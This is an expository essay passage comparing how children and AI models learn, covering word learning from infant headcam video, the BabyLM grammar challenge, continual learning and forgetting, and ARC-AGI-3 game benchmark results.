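Both counts also start at birth and leave out evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds less than a gigabyte, and much of that has little to do with the brain. That is far too little to contain anything like the knowledge in a pretrained model, but it could specify a good way of learning and a few starting assumptions. The right assumptions can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, as AXIOM's did in its games.

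If pretraining is comparable to evolution, a fair comparison with people would begin after pretraining. If it is more like childhood and school, it counts as experience in the denominator of Chollet's definition. It is probably some of each, since models also learn particular languages in pretraining, such as French, which people learn during their lives.

### Learning words from children's recordings

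In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported in *Science* that a network could learn some words from recordings of one child's experience. The recordings came from SAYCam, which *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes as about 500 hours of video from cameras worn by three children. Vong's team used 61 hours from one of them, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which is about 1% of the time the child was awake.

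The model was trained contrastively, as CLIP was, to match spoken words with pictures from the same moment. The word "ball" occurs in many sentences and balls appear in many scenes, but the two occur together more often than they would by chance, so their vectors gradually become similar.

In the main test, the network was given a word and chose among four pictures taken from the child's recordings. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 67%. When the team shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right scenes, the network's score fell almost to chance. On pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, the network scored only 35%.

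This was good evidence that a fairly general learning method can pick up some common nouns from a child's surroundings, with no built-in knowledge of words. But the network received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. It also benefited from the child's choices about where to look, since adults often talk about what a child is looking at.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one contrastive and one that writes captions, on BabyView, a larger collection of 863 hours of video from 31 children aged six to 30 months. They then did the same with three other datasets of similar size. They also measured how closely the words in each dataset matched the pictures, where 0 means no better than random pairing and 1 is the maximum. They tested each model on grammar and on words from its own training data. Guessing would score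 50%.

| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Contrastive model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView (children's cameras) | 0.01 | 54% | 51% |
| Ego4D (adults' cameras) | 0.02 | 51% | 49% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56% | 52% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 67% | 62% |

This result mostly agrees with Vong's once the number of choices is taken into account. Suppose a model identifies some words reliably and picks at random for the rest. A score of 35% with four choices then means it identifies about 13% of the words, which would give it 57% with two choices. The contrastive BabyView model scored 53% on individual words. Both studies therefore suggest that such models recognise few words outside the scenes they learned them in.

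Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between words and pictures. Scores fell steadily as they gave a larger share of photographs the wrong captions. But the contrastive model still scored 61% with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, so it can learn despite a lot of noise if the remaining captions are good. People rarely describe a scene to a baby the way a caption does. They say things like "let's go", or talk about something that happened earlier.

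Lin and colleagues contrast the models with infants, who learn successfully from this sort of experience, but infants get much more of it than the models do. A baby has been awake for 863 hours by the age of three or four months, and probably understands few words, if any. A 30-month-old has had more than ten times as much experience, mostly in one home with the same cups and voices. So the BabyView results don't establish that children learn more from an *equal* amount of experience. It would help to know how fast the models improve as the recordings get longer.

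### Learning grammar from 100 million words

Text allows a closer comparison, because researchers can limit a model to the number of words a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to do this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes limits of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, along with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

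One standard test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 89%. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% in early May. A model trained only on French got 86% on a similar test of Quebec French, but the sentences differ too much to compare scores across the two languages.

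The organisers reported that the 2023 winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words, at least on the challenge's own tests. A model therefore doesn't need trillions of words to learn a lot of grammar. The extra text seems to give it knowledge of the world and the ability to reason about it.

But a model can learn from the same number of words as a child and still learn in a different way. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, but not yet by mechanisms that are plausible for people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules allow a model to use unlimited computing power and to go through its text ten times. A child hears most sentences only once. In 2025, the winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks learned by filling in hidden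 words using the words on both sides of each gap, whereas a child hears the words in order.

The challenge is still useful for studying children. Researchers could remove a type of sentence from a model's training text and see which rules it still learns, an experiment nobody could ethically do on a child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) notes that this is one of the challenge's aims, because the less models differ from people, the more likely such results are to apply to both.

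Pictures haven't helped models learn language so far. The BabyLM organisers added a collection of images and text in 2024 (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*), but *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that no entry using it beat the organisers' own baseline models. Lin and colleagues tested language ability before and after training on BabyView's pictures. The contrastive model's text network fell slightly, from 72% to 71%, and the captioning model fell from 59% to 55%. Even well-captioned photographs made no real difference to the contrastive model's text network and harmed the captioning model.

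This is some evidence against the idea that sight can make up for a shortage of words, though current methods may just combine images and text badly. But blind children learn grammar too, so images may not have much to add.

### What children do with their experience

Children also influence what they experience. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds saw a toy apparently pass through a solid wall or float in the air. When they were then given the toy, those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They seemed to be testing whatever had surprised them, which a model can't do during pretraining.

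Other people also help children learn. In a study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, nine-month-old American infants learned to tell two Mandarin sounds apart over 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers. Infants who got the same material on video or as a sound recording showed no measurable learning. Toddlers can also use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to, even if they were looking at something else when they heard it. Following gaze would help with the kind of mismatched speech that the BabyView models couldn't handle. Lin and colleagues suggest that future models should use gaze and pointing, connect words to actions, and keep track of things people mentioned earlier.

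It is unclear how much of this help children need. In a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, Marisa Casillas and colleagues found that adults spoke directly to young children for less than four minutes an hour, but the children still reached the main language milestones at about the usual ages. The children could also watch and overhear other people, so the finding is stronger evidence that they don't need constant teaching than that they don't need company.

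Developers could copy some of these conditions. BabyLM has included a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, and reinforcement learning already trains models on the results of their own actions. Neither gives a model much control over what it learns about, because developers still choose the tasks.

### Do models only pass on what people know?

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that this difference affects what models can discover. They compare large models to writing, printing and libraries, which are very good at passing on what people already know. Children also learn by imitation, but they try to find out what is true about the world and come up with new ways of doing things.

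In one of their experiments, children and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help; a teapot, which has a round base; and a stove. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven chose objects like the teapot about 85% of the time. GPT-4 did so about 75% of the time, and some other models did much worse. Models were better at saying which objects usually go together.

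The models in that experiment are now very old, and the paper's subtitle says that models can't do these things "(Yet)". In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they don't just repeat what people have written. GPT-5 also did better than adults at finding blickets, a task whose answer couldn't have been in its training text. Reinforcement learning is part of the explanation, because a model rewarded when its program runs or its proof checks is no longer only imitating people.

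Children may also be less inventive than the argument implies. In a 2011 study, Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a pipe cleaner and asked them to get a small bucket out of a tall tube. Few children under five thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook, but almost all could make one after watching an adult do it.

Gopnik could reply that people chose the mathematical problems, and that a proof is either valid or not. A child has to decide what is worth finding out, usually with nobody to check the answer. This claim is narrower than the 2023 one, but input-output benchmarks with fixed goals don't refute it.

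### Why models don't keep learning

The zeros that Hendrycks and colleagues gave for long-term memory storage reflect a more persistent difference. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model can correct a mistake in one conversation and repeat it an hour later in another.

Developers could keep adjusting the parameters, but new learning tends to damage old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has three parameters, *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. It answers an old question with *a* + *b*, which gives the correct answer, 2. It answers a new question with *b* + *c*, which gives 1 when the correct answer is 0. Ordinary training lowers *b* and *c* by a half each, which corrects the new answer but changes the old one to 1.5. Setting *c* to −1 and leaving *b* alone would have made both answers right, but training only on the new question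 provides no information that favors this change.

One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. The brain may do something similar, because the hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep. Replaying old examples takes a lot of computation for a model trained on trillions of words, so researchers are looking for methods that need less. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model learned to write its own study notes about a passage and then trained on them. It later answered 47% of questions about such passages correctly without having the text available, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as it trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

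*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) presents a method for teaching a model new facts by changing only the few parameters it uses much more for those facts than for other text. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 89%. With the new method it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts about equally well. These were small models learning isolated facts, which is much easier than learning a profession over several years.

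The other approach is to leave the parameters unchanged and use the context window. A model's internal vectors change as it reads examples in a conversation, and it can save notes to read later. This works well for anything one can write down, such as "the red door opens from the left". It is less promising for a robot that needs to learn how hard to squeeze a towel.

### Learning a game by playing it

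ARC-AGI-3 is the best test of how far this second approach can go. ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March with hundreds of hand-made games that come without stated rules, instructions or goals. A model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to act to find out what the objects do and how to win, then use what it has learned on harder levels.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took on their first attempt, so it measures how much experience of the game the model needed. About 500 members of the public played the games. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best player on each level, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky runs. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The change makes high scores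 easier to get and may account for some of the improvement since March.

It can't account for most of it. People can solve all the games, while the best models scored 0.26% at launch. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. These are the newest scores on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

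| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

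In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The memory tools also preserve its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that such tools greatly improved GPT-5.6's scores. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same tools. The set-up with memory tools is arguably closer to the human test, since people didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move.

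With the memory tools, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. ARC Prize's human testers were ordinary members of the public, so a skilled player might still beat the model. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 attempts by people.

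The models learned all this without changing their parameters. GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes about where things were, what each action did and what it planned to do next. Zeng and colleagues had models write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and plan with it. They reported about 99% on the public games using models from before GPT-6. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 76% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model running on a single graphics card. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts.

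So foundation models no longer always need far more examples than people do. They can learn a small, unfamiliar system from very little experience, at least when they can take notes. But the number of actions in a game doesn't include the trillions of words the model was trained on beforehand, or any practice on similar games. One version of Frieder's system, for example, used parameters trained by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games. People also bring years of experience to the games, but they have read far less text.

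The games also differ from most of what children learn about because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal, though the player has to discover it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. These tasks should better test the claim Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik made about innovation.
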